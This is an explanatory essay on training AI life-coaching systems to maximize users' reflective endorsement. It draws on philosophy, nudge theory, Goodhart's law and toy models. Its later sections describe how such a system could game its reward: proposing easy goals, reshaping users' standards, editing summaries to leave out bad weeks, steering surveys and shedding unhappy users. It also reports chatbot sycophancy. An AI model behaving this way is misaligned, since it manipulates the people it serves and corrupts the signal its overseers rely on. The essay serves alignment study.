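# Reflective endorsement as an optimization target for AI systems that propose life goals

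## Judging an AI's proposals by endorsement on reflection

A life-design system is an AI system that proposes goals, challenges or projects for a person and helps that person pursue them. For example, it might suggest learning Portuguese to a retired nurse, break the work into weekly steps and check in every Sunday. Reflective endorsement ("endorsement" from here on) is a person's approval of a goal or project after thinking it over, including whether they want to be someone who pursues it. Endorsement is an obvious candidate for telling good proposals from bad ones, because it leaves the judgment to the person whose life it is. It is harder to know what happens once developers train the system to increase endorsement.

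### Systems that already propose goals

Modest versions of such systems are on the market. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) name the planning tools Notion AI and Motion and the coaching products BetterUp and Rocky.ai among those that write goals, tasks or plans for their users. In May 2026 Google announced a Gemini-based health coach that helps people identify weekly "targets" and makes daily suggestions. Android Authority reported that more than 500,000 people had tried a preview and sent in over a million pieces of feedback. Academic researchers also build coaches, such as the one described in *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (2026), which asks university students open questions and helps them set and refine goals.

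The measured benefits of AI goal coaching are small. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set three career goals with an AI coach, with a written questionnaire on much the same topics, or with no support. Two weeks later, the coached group reported more progress than the unsupported group (3.45 against 3.02 on a seven-point scale), but not significantly more than the questionnaire group (3.34).

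Many people ask a general chatbot what to do instead of using a specialized product. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a random sample of one million conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026. About 639,000 remained after filtering for unique users, and an automatic classifier identified roughly 38,000 of those (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of these and careers 26%, with relationships and personal finance well behind. Most of these people presumably want help with a decision they already face, whereas a life-design system also supplies the goal.

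Anthropic also measured sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising people more than the facts warrant. An AI grader checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users argued with Claude and 9% when they did not. Anthropic then trained newer models on synthetic relationship conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, though the company could not say how much of the drop came from that training. The figures cover only Claude's users, and transcripts cannot show what anyone did with the advice. Still, spirituality and relationships are close to the topics a life-design system would have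 to cover.

Nick Bostrom takes the idea much further in *Deep Utopia* (2024). Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of the book that Bostrom separates a post-work society, where machines do the jobs, from a "post-instrumental" one, where machines would also be better at nearly anything else a person might attempt, even keeping fit. In the second kind of society, AI could design tasks and challenges for people, which Bostrom calls "artificial purpose". In the Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), Bostrom uses golf as the model. A golfer adopts an arbitrary goal that includes limits on the means, since carrying the ball to the hole by hand would defeat the point. Bostrom adds that people can give a friend a purpose by coming to care whether the friend does a certain thing. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* illustrates this with one person pledging to be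 sad unless another climbs Everest, a scheme the reviewer finds "a little gimmicky".

The problem can arise without a utopia. Lena is fifty, in good health, and has enough money that she no longer needs to work. She has perhaps thirty years ahead of her, and she asks a life-design system for a project for the next five. It proposes that she learn the cello well enough to play in an amateur string quartet, finds her a teacher and plans her practice. As in golf, the goal includes limits on the means, so Lena has to play the part herself even though software could play it better.

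### Wanting, and wanting to want

The idea of endorsement draws heavily on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. Notes from Pomona College define a first-order desire as a desire to do something, a second-order desire as a desire to have some first-order desire, and a second-order volition as a desire that a given first-order desire be the one that moves you to act. Lecture notes from MIT illustrate this with two drug addicts. One craves the drug and wants not to want it. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, also craves it but does not care which of their desires they act on. Lena may want both to practise the cello and to watch television. Her endorsement concerns whether she wants the desire to practise to be the one that determines how she spends her evenings. Frankfurt's definitions do not say how carefully a person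 must form such a preference, so endorsement adds the requirement that the person has thought it over.

Immediate approval, by contrast, is a reaction given on the spot, such as a thumbs-up. Chatbot companies collect it in bulk because it costs almost nothing, and they sometimes train on it. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture on training language models from human feedback, Lambert recounts that OpenAI trained on it for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update three days after release because the model was validating nearly anything users told it. If Lena clicks thumbs-up on the cello proposal, she records that it appealed to her at that moment. She might regret the cello by the second winter even if she loves the idea now, or be glad of it for the rest of her life after disliking it at first.

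Some measurements fall between immediate approval and endorsement on reflection. Chi and colleagues asked 470 American adults to write a reflection on their past year. Some participants then wrote three goals of their own, while the others received three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had drafted from their reflection, and retyped them word for word. On a standard checklist (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant, time-bound), the AI's goals scored 4.69 out of 5 and the self-written ones 3.70. But participants agreed less with the statement "I feel that this goal reflects what I truly want" when the AI had written the goals, rating it 4.92 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.30 for self-written goals. Two weeks later, 46.6% of the people with AI-written goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 72.8% of those who wrote their own. The statement is worded to measure endorsement,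 but people rated it in the same short session in which they first saw the goals, as they would if they were giving immediate approval. If a developer used the same question in a satisfaction pop-up, the answers would also involve very little reflection, even if the developer labelled the result "endorsement".

### What "endorsed on reflection" leaves open

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, offer a formal definition that shows how much a designer has to settle. Write τ for the whole course of events up to some end date: in Lena's case, five years of practice, lessons and conversations with the system, along with the changes in what she believes and cares about. Write θ for her preferences on the last day. A quantity D(τ; θ) then measures her dissatisfaction as she looks back. It is high if, by the standards she holds at the end, she would prefer some readily available change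 to those years, and low if she stands by them. The system's conduct is acceptable only if

D(τ; θ) ≤ ε,

where ε is the amount of regret the designer will tolerate. Kanwal and Tran point out that the result depends on the end date, and that a designer could instead require endorsement over a stretch of time or add up regret at a discount. They leave open how to elicit D, which parts of the past count as open to revision, and how to combine the layers of a person's preferences when passing wants, practical goals, identity and values disagree.

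The formula uses Lena's judgment after the project, when she knows what the life is like and has been partly shaped by it. A designer could also ask her before the project, when she still has her old standards but has never held a bow. Or the designer could appeal to an idealized Lena who knows every relevant fact and reasons without haste or error. Nobody can interview this idealized Lena, so in practice someone has to model what she would say.

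Lena's endorsement may also depend on when she is asked. In the first year she is mostly playing scales badly. On the night of the quartet's first concert she would probably endorse anything, and six months later she may be less enthusiastic.

She also needs information, and someone has to choose what to tell her. She might judge the cello proposal differently if she learned that the system had ruled out a boatbuilding course because people like her tended to rate it lower.

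People's answers can depend on who asks and how the question is worded. Kanwal and Tran review a long line of research in which people's stated preferences shift with how a question is posed; for instance, more people favor a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. The person's relationship with the asker may matter too. Schimpf and colleagues found that people who had planned their goals with the AI coach felt more accountable for them than people in either of the other groups. Someone who feels answerable to a coach may hesitate to tell that coach the whole project was a mistake, and might give an outside interviewer a different answer.

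Finally, the question must specify what the person is endorsing. Lena could be glad of the cello but wish the five years as a whole had been less narrow. She could also approve of both but be angry to discover that the system had timed its proposal for a week when she was lonely. The project, the life and the manner of proposing need separate questions, because a single rating from one to seven will not distinguish between them.

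### The training loop

Once the designer has settled all of this, developers need a reward function, the rule that scores outcomes, to train the system on the answers. Researchers also use the term for a person's own standards of judgment, which, unlike a fixed scoring rule, can change while the system is in use. The loop then runs as follows.

1. **Propose.** The system suggests projects to many people and keeps a record of each person's situation, the project and the way it presented the project.
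2. **Pursue.** People take up the projects or drop them, with the system coaching along the way.
3. **Ask.** On the chosen date someone puts the chosen question to them and turns each answer into a score.
4. **Fit a model.** Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score from the record, since they cannot wait five years for a verdict on every new proposal.
5. **Train.** Developers adjust the life-design system so that its proposals and coaching get high predicted scores. The new version goes out to users, and the loop starts again.

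After step 4 the system trains on a prediction of what people would say instead of what they said, and that prediction is based on the people who were still answering. That group shrinks quickly. Of the 470 people in the experiment by Chi and colleagues, 332 came back after two weeks. Schimpf and colleagues could analyze 323 of their 517, after removing people who failed attention checks. In both trials the people who left resembled those who stayed on the traits the researchers compared. It would be risky to assume the same over five years, because people who gave up the cello in year two have less reason to fill in a survey about it.

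Developers can apply the same pressure without retraining the system. They can have it draft a hundred projects for Lena and show her only the one with the highest predicted score, or test two versions of it on different users and keep the one that gets more endorsement.

All of these procedures are subject to Goodhart's law, which Lambert quotes in its common wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to Lambert, the reward model's score usually keeps rising while independent measures of quality improve for a while and then decline.

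A life-design system can earn a high score in two ways. One is fit, meaning that the project serves Lena well, apart from anything the system did to win her endorsement. The other is engineered endorsement, which exists because the system influenced her standards, memory or reflection. For example, it might send her a cheerful monthly summary that leaves out the weeks she wanted to quit, until she remembers the five years as happier than they were. Her answer in year five and the system's reward could be the same in both cases. A policy is the system's rule for choosing what to do. An objective has an influence incentive if every best-scoring policy changes the person's standards from the baseline, which is how they would have developed without the system.

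Philosophers disagree about how much fit and endorsement can differ. On the evidential view, Lena's endorsement is a sign that the cello is good for her, much as a high thermometer reading is a sign of fever. On the constitutive view, her endorsement is part of what makes the cello good for her.

The loop above uses endorsement as a target, a quantity the system increases. Endorsement can also be a constraint, a minimum the system must meet while it pursues something else. Kanwal and Tran's system, for example, is designed to improve an estimate of the person's well-being, but the limit on regret rules out some ways of doing so. Endorsement can also be a test, a check that others run and that plays no part in training. An outside auditor might interview a sample of users in year five and publish the share who stand by their projects, while the developers keep those answers away from the reward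 model. The company can easily turn this test into a target by releasing whichever version did best with the auditor.

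## The case for endorsement as the target

A developer who doesn't score a life-design system by endorsement has to score it by something else, such as how long people use it or how well their lives match a list of things that are supposed to be good for people. Supporters of endorsement think Lena does worse under any of these.

### Who decides what is good for Lena

Suppose the developers of a system with a few million users score projects by the friendships people make, the skills they gain and the exercise they get. A small product team has to choose those three measures and decide how much each one counts, and in doing so it decides what a good retirement looks like for all those users. If Lena would rather spend five years alone with a telescope, the system still scores higher by steering her into a choir. If the developers score by endorsement instead, Lena can give the telescope full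 marks even if her neighbor prefers the choir.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein took a similar view in their book *Nudge* (2008). A nudge steers people toward an option without taking any options away, as when an employer enrolls its staff in a pension plan that they are free to leave. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which can find a better route than the driver would, to a destination the driver chooses. Sunstein accepts that this is paternalism about means, but he thinks the "as judged by themselves" standard keeps it in check.

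The standard is easy to apply when people already know what they want. Sunstein's character Edna, a professor, thinks she should join her university's retirement plan but never gets around to it. She is very glad when the university enrolls her automatically. Another character, Ted, smokes and wishes he had never started, and quits after the government puts graphic images on cigarette packages. A life-design system could help Lena in the same way if she had wanted to play the cello since she was twenty, or if she kept meaning to practise but watched television instead. The developers could check the result against what she had wanted all along.

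Other cases are harder because people will say they are better off whichever way they are nudged. Sunstein imagines Mary, whose default health plan is a cheap one with thin coverage. She likes it and has no interest in switching, but if her default were an expensive plan with broad coverage, she would like that one just as much. Thomas, who is seriously ill, cannot decide whether to have a risky operation. He agrees to have it if his doctor recommends it and dwells on what he stands to lose by refusing, and he agrees not to if the doctor advises against it and dwells on what he stands to lose by going ahead.

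Lena is closer to Mary and Thomas than to Edna. She went to the system because she did not know what to do with the next five years. Suppose it proposed the cello and she ends up glad. If it had proposed the boatbuilding course, she might have been just as glad.

The economist Robert Sugden thinks cases like these show that the standard fails. In *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), a reply to Sunstein, he argues that Thomas's view of what would make him better off depends on how the doctor presents the choice, so it cannot settle how the doctor ought to present it. Sugden also argues that psychology gives no grounds for avoiding this problem by assuming that Thomas has a hidden, stable preference, which he would reveal if he had all the facts and made no mistakes. If he is right, the idealized Lena who knows everything and reasons perfectly may have no settled answer about the cello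 either.

Sunstein concedes that when a nudge creates the preference that later approves of it, the person's own judgment does not pick out a single best nudge. The choice architect (his term for whoever arranges the options) then has to look into people's welfare directly or find out what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. But he thinks the standard still rules out some nudges. In his example, Gretchen enjoys high-calorie lunches until her employer puts the salad at the front of the cafeteria. She starts choosing salad and likes it. Had she disliked it, the new layout would have failed the standard. Sunstein admits that this is not entirely comforting, and he brings up the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

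Sugden answers that Sunstein treats people's judgments after a nudge as more settled than they are. Thomas could see the opposite framing on a medical website shortly before the operation and wish he had refused. Similarly, Lena, happy with her quartet, might spend an evening with a friend who builds boats and come home thinking she had wasted five years.

The two also disagree about how common the easy cases are. Sunstein asked about 200 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said they did. Sugden objects that the question covered every part of life and any issue "large or small", and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them. He cites a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, where a "panic button"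 that locks gamblers out for a fixed period led to about 3,000 locked accounts a week, or roughly one user in 900 each week. Neither figure is directly about five-year projects, but people who already know what they want have less need of a system that proposes goals, so a large share of the cases life-design systems handle are probably hard ones.

The argument from Lena's authority still holds after this exchange, but in a weaker form. Her endorsement can rule out projects she would come to resent, but it often can't settle the choice between two she would come to like. A supporter can reply that choosing either of those overrides nothing she wants. That reply has a real drawback, since it leaves the company free to favor whichever project sells more lessons. Even so, any rival standard that relies on Lena's views at some point also faces Sugden's problem, and one that ignores them returns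 the decision to the product team.

### Whether anything can be good for Lena without her endorsement

In "Foundations of Liberal Equality" (1990), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the stronger claim that nothing makes a person's life better unless the person comes to endorse it. Suppose someone pressures Lena into the quartet. She plays well and makes three friends, but she always thinks of it as a pointless way for an adult to spend five years. On a view that lists the ingredients of a good life, the music, skill and friendship have made her life better whatever she thinks of them. On Dworkin's view they have not, because a good life has to fit the convictions of the person living it, a fit he called integrity. If he was right, anyone who tries to improve Lena's life against her convictions will fail unless she comes to endorse the change.

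Dworkin added the proviso that a change someone else brings about does not improve a person's life, even if the person endorses it, when the methods used to secure the endorsement weakened the person's ability to reflect on the merits of the change. If the system had kept Lena too busy or too flattered to ask whether she wanted any of this, her approval in year five would not count. The proviso excludes one important kind of engineered endorsement, so supporters of the target can say that they never meant to reward it. It is harder to apply in training, because a score from one to seven does not show how Lena arrived at it. The developers would need a separate way to find out how well she was able to reflect.

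*Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) objects that Dworkin's limits on which later endorsements count are arbitrary. It also criticizes him for concentrating on profound ethical convictions, since people hold many of their convictions without much reflection and the law inevitably helps to shape them. The point about law also applies to a system that talks to Lena every week about what matters to her. If most of what she believes about a good retirement comes from magazines and neighbors, it is hard to say when the system's contribution begins to undermine her judgment.

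The philosopher T. M. Wilkinson rejects Dworkin's requirement altogether, for three reasons. The first is that people can make important mistakes about their own lives. A man might think so little of himself that he dismisses his friends' affection as politeness, yet it seems incredible that their friendship does him no good at all. Dworkin could narrow the requirement to allow for such cases, but Wilkinson argues that it would then no longer rule out much of the paternalism Dworkin wanted to exclude.

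Wilkinson's second reason is that people change their minds. Suppose Lena loves the cello for four years and rejects it in the fifth. Were the first four years good for her at the time, and did they stop being good for her when she changed her mind? If she instead hated it for four years and came to value it in the fifth, did the earlier years become good for her afterwards? Wilkinson thinks no reading of the requirement gives sensible answers. This is a practical problem for a developer, who has to choose when to run the survey.

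Wilkinson also denies that the value of integrity supports Dworkin's conclusion about paternalism. For example, if somebody pushes Lena into the quartet and she later comes, on reflection, to believe in it, she is then living by her own convictions, even though she joined because she was pushed.

These are objections to the claim that nothing counts without endorsement. They are compatible with the weaker claim that a project does Lena more good if she endorses it. That is still a constitutive view, like Dworkin's, because it treats her endorsement as part of the good and not merely as a sign of it. Sunstein mostly holds the evidential view. He writes that the goal is welfare and that people's own judgments are "a good (if imperfect) way to test" whether a nudge has increased it.

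The two views lead to different conclusions about the same training run. Suppose the system teaches Lena to hear things in string quartets that she could not hear before, and her endorsement rises as a result. On the constitutive view, the rise itself improves her life, provided she can still reflect properly, so a system trained to increase endorsement is trained to increase something that matters. On the evidential view, the rise matters only if it reflects some other gain, such as the pleasure she now takes in listening; otherwise, the system has changed the evidence without improving her life.

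The constitutive view gives supporters of the target their best philosophical support, but it shows only that a good life needs enough endorsement. Bread needs yeast, but adding as much as possible does not make better bread. To justify a system that maximizes endorsement, a supporter has to add the premise that more endorsement is always better, and Dworkin's argument does not supply it.

### Compared with what developers already measure

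The practical argument depends less on philosophy. Developers of consumer software already train and select their systems on some target, often engagement, measured in clicks, minutes and return visits, so endorsement only has to be a better target than the one they use now.

There is decent evidence that engagement is a poor guide to what people value. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment from before the 2018 US midterm elections in which researchers had a random group of people deactivate Facebook. The group followed the news less, became less politically polarized, and reported greater well-being. Facebook would have counted their earlier visits as engagement, even though they reported feeling better without them. Kanwal and Tran also cite research in which recommender systems made people's consumption more alike over time without making them more satisfied overall.

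Smitha Milli and colleagues made a more direct comparison in an audit of Twitter. They asked users about the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked for them and about the posts they would have seen in reverse-chronological order. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking had picked. Those posts were more hostile to the other political side, and users said they felt worse about that side after reading them. When the researchers ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead, users saw less angry and hostile material, but they may also have seen more posts that agreed with views they already held.

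Users in that audit answered soon after reading each post, so their answers are closer to immediate approval than to endorsement. Even so, the answers captured something that clicks had missed. Similarly, in the goal-setting experiment by Chi and colleagues, asking people whether the goals reflected what they wanted would have given a developer a better idea of who would follow through than relying on the checklist, which favored the AI's goals.

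All of these comparisons give endorsement an advantage, because engineers had spent years optimizing Twitter's ranking for engagement and nobody had optimized it for the answers to the researchers' survey. The evidence supports asking people what they think of the results, but it is much weaker evidence about how informative their answers would be after a system had trained on them for just as long.

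### Who uses the standard

Anthropic uses a version of the standard in its guidance for Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) warns the model against encouraging people to rely on it too much, and says that acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply supply it, but the case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own skills. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

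For Lena, this would probably allow software to find her a teacher and transcribe her parts. If she had said she wanted to become a musician in her own right, it would count against the system making all her musical decisions.

The sentence guides judgment and does not set up a score. It uses the word "would", so Claude has to estimate what someone would think after reflecting. The document does not call for asking that person a year later and rewarding the model for a favorable answer. Askell and colleagues say that they generally prefer cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules. They also include other considerations around the sentence, such as a warning about technology that serves people's short-term interest at long-term cost, and they point the model to what people have long recognized as corrosive in a relationship, including flattery, manipulation and isolation.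 The constitution plays a part in training, so the standard presumably shapes the model to some degree. But a model trained to weigh one consideration among many is under much less pressure to inflate it than a model trained to increase one number.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a purer version in 2014, which he called approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. It has no goal in the usual sense. If Lena were the overseer, the system would estimate, before proposing the cello, how highly she would rate that proposal after a month of careful thought.

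The training loop described earlier rewards the system for what Lena says in year five, so anything that changes her answer by then can raise the reward. An approval-directed agent instead looks for actions she would approve of if she considered them now. A misleading monthly summary should do badly, because Lena would disapprove of it if she thought it through. Nobody carries out the month of careful thought, however, so the agent has to estimate her approval. The design therefore depends on an accurate model of how Lena would think, which developers have few ways to check.

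### Endorsement as a limit

Kanwal and Tran keep endorsement and give it a smaller job, as a limit on how the system may pursue the person's well-being. The system's estimate of that well-being can be written R̂(τ). With τ, D and ε as before, and θ_T for the person's preferences on the final date T, the design comes to this:

choose the policy with the highest expected R̂(τ), among those for which D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

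They judge from the final date because people sometimes regret what they enjoyed at the time, and sometimes stand by what they found unpleasant. They add four other conditions, including one on how much and how quickly the system may change a person's preferences.

A limit presses less hard than a target because it stops rewarding improvement once the system has met it. Take three ways the system might run Lena's five years, with invented numbers:

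| Plan | Estimated well-being R̂ | Dissatisfaction D |
|---|---|---|
| Cello, with honest monthly reviews | 80 | 0.30 |
| Cello, with reviews that leave out the bad weeks | 78 | 0.10 |
| A pleasant record-listening club | 60 | 0.20 |

If the developers make endorsement the target, the system chooses the edited reviews because they have the lowest D. If they use it as a limit with the tolerance ε set at 0.35, all three plans pass. The system then chooses the honest reviews, because lowering dissatisfaction that is already within the tolerance no longer counts in favor of the edited ones.

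The same idea has a standard form in the mathematics of optimization. In well-behaved problems, a system that maximizes R̂ under a limit acts as if it were maximizing

R̂ − λ(D − ε),

where λ is a price on dissatisfaction. A developer who makes endorsement part of the target fixes that price above zero and keeps it there, so there is always something to gain by pushing D down further. Under a limit, the price is zero whenever D is below ε at the best plan, and it rises above zero only when the limit gets in the way.

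This protection depends on the tolerance. If the developers lower ε to 0.15, only the edited reviews pass, and the system has the same reason to choose them as it would under a target. A cautious developer who sets a very strict limit on regret could therefore restore the pressure the limit was meant to relieve. The protection also depends on the estimate R̂. Kanwal and Tran's system forms it from the person's behavior, feedback and language, and their notion of well-being includes satisfying the person's preferences. If the edited reviews also made Lena sound happier in her weekly conversations, R̂ might rise from 78 to 85, and the system would choose them under either tolerance.

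The other difficulty is that the system helps shape the person who judges its proposals. In Kanwal and Tran's model, a person's preferences at each step depend on their previous preferences, their beliefs and circumstances, what the system did, and how the interaction presented things to them. The final preferences, θ_T, result from this whole process, so, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge, the system helps produce the signals it optimizes. Five years of lessons, encouragement and weekly conversation about music would tend to produce a Lena who thinks music was worth five years, while five years in a boatyard with the same encouragement might produce a Lena who thinks the same of boats. Each would look back by standards the system had helped form, and D could be low for both.

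## The case that optimizing endorsement leads to manipulation

Critics of endorsement as a target expect a system trained on Lena's answer in year five to produce engineered endorsement as well as better projects. They also expect more of the improvement in scores to come from changing how she judges as systems get better at talking to people. This could happen even if the company doesn't want it and the system has no plans of its own.

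### Four ways to score higher without a better project

The simplest way for the system to raise its endorsement score is to propose undemanding goals. If it had suggested that Lena join a club that listens to string quartets on records, she could hardly have failed at it, and so would probably not have regretted it. In year five she could compare the club with her life before it, but not with the quartet she never joined. Some easy projects do suit people, but the score is the same for a club that suits her and a club that merely gave her nothing to regret.

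The system can also change Lena's standards. Kanwal and Tran review research finding that after people make a choice, they come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. This happens most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, and Lena came to the system because she had no firm preference. Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence that people tend to persist with something they have invested in after they would do better to stop. A system could exploit both tendencies by having Lena pick the cello from a list of three projects, buy a good instrument in the first month and tell her friends about it.

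Lena has to think the project over before she can endorse it, and the system can steer that reflection. It could ask what she has learned before it asks whether she is glad, schedule the interview for the morning after a concert, and remind her of the summer course in Italy but not of the winter when she nearly quit. It could do all this with fair questions and true reminders. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that the order and wording of survey questions affect the answers, and conclude that asking people what they prefer is itself an intervention.

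Finally, the system can raise its average rating by losing dissatisfied users before they are surveyed. Suppose 100 people take up projects. By year five, 60 would rate theirs 6 out of 7 and 40 would rate theirs 2, for an average of 4.4. If the coaching becomes slow and dull for the dissatisfied users and 30 of them cancel, the average among those who remain is 5.4, although nobody's project has improved. The developers could count every missing answer as a 1, but then the system would gain by keeping people subscribed, whether or not it helped them.

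The system can distort Lena's memory in this way without intending to or having any concept of her memory. Some of the monthly summaries that a language model writes will happen to leave out the bad weeks. If people who get those summaries give slightly higher scores in year five, the reward model learns to score such summaries higher, and the next round of training makes them more common.

The system does not need to plan ahead either. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider a recommender system that always picks the single item with the best predicted effect on some long-term measure, such as whether users stay. If its developers keep retraining it on the results and its predictions become accurate enough, the recommender ends up behaving like a system that plans for the long term. Carroll and colleagues add that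 accurate predictions are hard to get and that real users keep changing. Still, a life-design system that only chooses its next message to Lena could learn a five-year pattern of influence this way, because the score it predicts arrives after five years.

### Splitting effort between the project and the person

A small model shows how the balance can shift. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the system has a fixed amount of effort B to spend on Lena. It spends x on finding a suitable project and helping her with it, and y on shaping her standards, memory and reflection. Then

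endorsement = fit + shaping,

fit = 4 + √x, shaping = k·y, x + y = B,

where k is the amount of endorsement that one unit of shaping effort buys. The square root gives the search for a project diminishing returns: early effort rules out terrible projects, while later effort chooses between good ones.

An extra unit of effort on the project raises endorsement by about 1/(2√x), and an extra unit of shaping raises it by k. A system that maximizes endorsement therefore works on the project until the two are equal:

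1/(2√x) = k, which gives x = 1/(4k²).

After this point, all further effort goes into shaping. If B is too small to reach it, the system does no shaping at all.

| Persuasiveness k | Total effort B | Effort on project x | Effort on shaping y | Fit | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
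| 0.25 | 36 | 4 | 32 | 6 | 14 |

In the first three rows, the system becomes more persuasive while its total effort stays at 16. Fit falls from 8 to 6 to 5 as endorsement rises from 8 to 9 to 12.5. A developer who saw only the last column would conclude that the product was improving. The system gains from shaping only once k passes 0.125, so at k = 0.1 the same objective produces a perfectly honest system. A developer could therefore test an early version, find nothing wrong, and release a more persuasive version that behaves differently under the same reward function.

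At k = 0.25, increasing total effort from 4 to 16 to 36 raises endorsement from 6 to 9 to 14 but leaves fit at 6. A system that spent all 36 units on the project would have reached a fit of 10.

The result that fit stops improving depends on assuming that shaping never has diminishing returns. If shaping were k·√y instead, the best split would give the project a constant share of the effort, 1/(1 + k²). With k = 0.5 that share is four fifths, and at B = 36 fit would be about 9.4, not far short of 10. So the size of the loss depends on whether the system runs out of ways to persuade Lena before it runs out of ways to help her. That probably varies from person to person, and it may change as systems improve.

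More effort never makes Lena worse off in this model, but it can when her answer leaves out things that compete with the project for her time. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth studies a model in which several good things draw on the same limited resources and the measure counts only some of them. Maximizing the measure then drives the uncounted things to their lowest possible level, because any resources spent on them could have raised the measure instead.

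In Neth's example, the true value is x + y, where x and y are two goods such as happiness and beauty. Resources limit people to combinations with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the measure counts only x. Optimizing it takes someone who starts at x = 3 and y = 3, a total of 6, to about x = 4.25 and y = 0, a total of 4.25. Someone who starts at x = 2 and y = 2 ends in the same place but is slightly better off. Neth concludes that optimizing such a measure eventually makes things worse if people already have some uncounted good and losing all of it would outweigh any possible gain. Lena is healthy and financially secure, so she may well be in that position. If the survey covers only the cello, for example, it leaves out the evenings she used to spend with her sister.

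A supporter can answer that endorsement is supposed to cover everything, and that Lena would mention her sister if the loss mattered to her. But to mention it, she would have to notice the loss and remember it when someone asked.

Neth also considers a remedy: optimize the measure until things start getting worse, then stop. This requires a way to tell when that happens. A town that optimizes test scores can send someone to sit in on lessons, but the developers of a life-design system may have chosen endorsement because they have no better gauge of how a person's life is going, and endorsement never falls in the table. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more generally in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization becomes harmful.

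### Picking the best of a thousand proposals

Selection can mislead even if the system does nothing to Lena. Suppose it drafts 1,000 proposals for her and predicts how much she would endorse each. Each prediction is the project's fit plus an independent error. Both follow the standard normal (bell-shaped) distribution when measured from their averages in units of their spread.

The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24. The sum of fit and error has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so the winning proposal scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Since fit and error vary equally, each accounts for half of that score on average, so the winner's fit is about 2.3. The winner still fits better than roughly 99% of the proposals, but its score is about twice its actual fit.

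Searching more proposals widens the gap between score and fit. The best of 10 proposals scores about 2.2 and has a fit of about 1.1, so the score overstates the fit by 1.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for the best of 1,000. A larger error also widens the gap. If the error is twice as spread out as fit, fit accounts for only a fifth of the winning score, or about 1.4 out of 7.2. In all these cases, though, Lena is better off with the winner than with a proposal picked at random.

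That reassurance can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, as with stock returns. A rough imitation replaces the bell-shaped error with a 1-in-500 chance that a proposal gets 10 extra points for a reason unrelated to fit, such as a flattering story about the person's hidden talent. A batch of 1,000 contains at least one such proposal about 86% of the time, and one of them then wins almost regardless of its fit. The winner's fit in those batches averages only about 0.5, although the batch usually contains a proposal with a fit above 3.

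Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose someone accepts only options that score above some bar, and the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does. As the bar rises, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average for all options. If the error is still independent but its tail is light enough, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options instead rises without limit.

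Kwa and colleagues focused mainly on a common safeguard, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when a system departs too far from its original behavior, as measured by KL divergence. With heavy-tailed errors, the system can get a very high average score while keeping this penalty tiny. It behaves normally nearly all the time, but with a small probability of about c/t it does something that scores more than t. This adds at least about c to the average score, however large c is, while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows.

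Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward prevents this particular failure, and a survey scored from one to seven is already bounded. Developers would have to apply the same bounds to the reward model, because its predictions can otherwise fall outside the scale. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also appeared to have light tails.

However, light tails are not enough if the error depends on fit. In one of their examples, proposals with middling fit have errors twice as spread out as fit, while very good and very bad proposals have none. The errors average zero at every level of fit, but the highest scores still go to middling proposals with large positive errors. Selecting for the highest scores therefore brings average fit back to its starting value of zero.

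*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows how the strong form can arise when the measure's largest errors occur where the true value is low, and gives an example in which maximizing the measure minimizes the goal.

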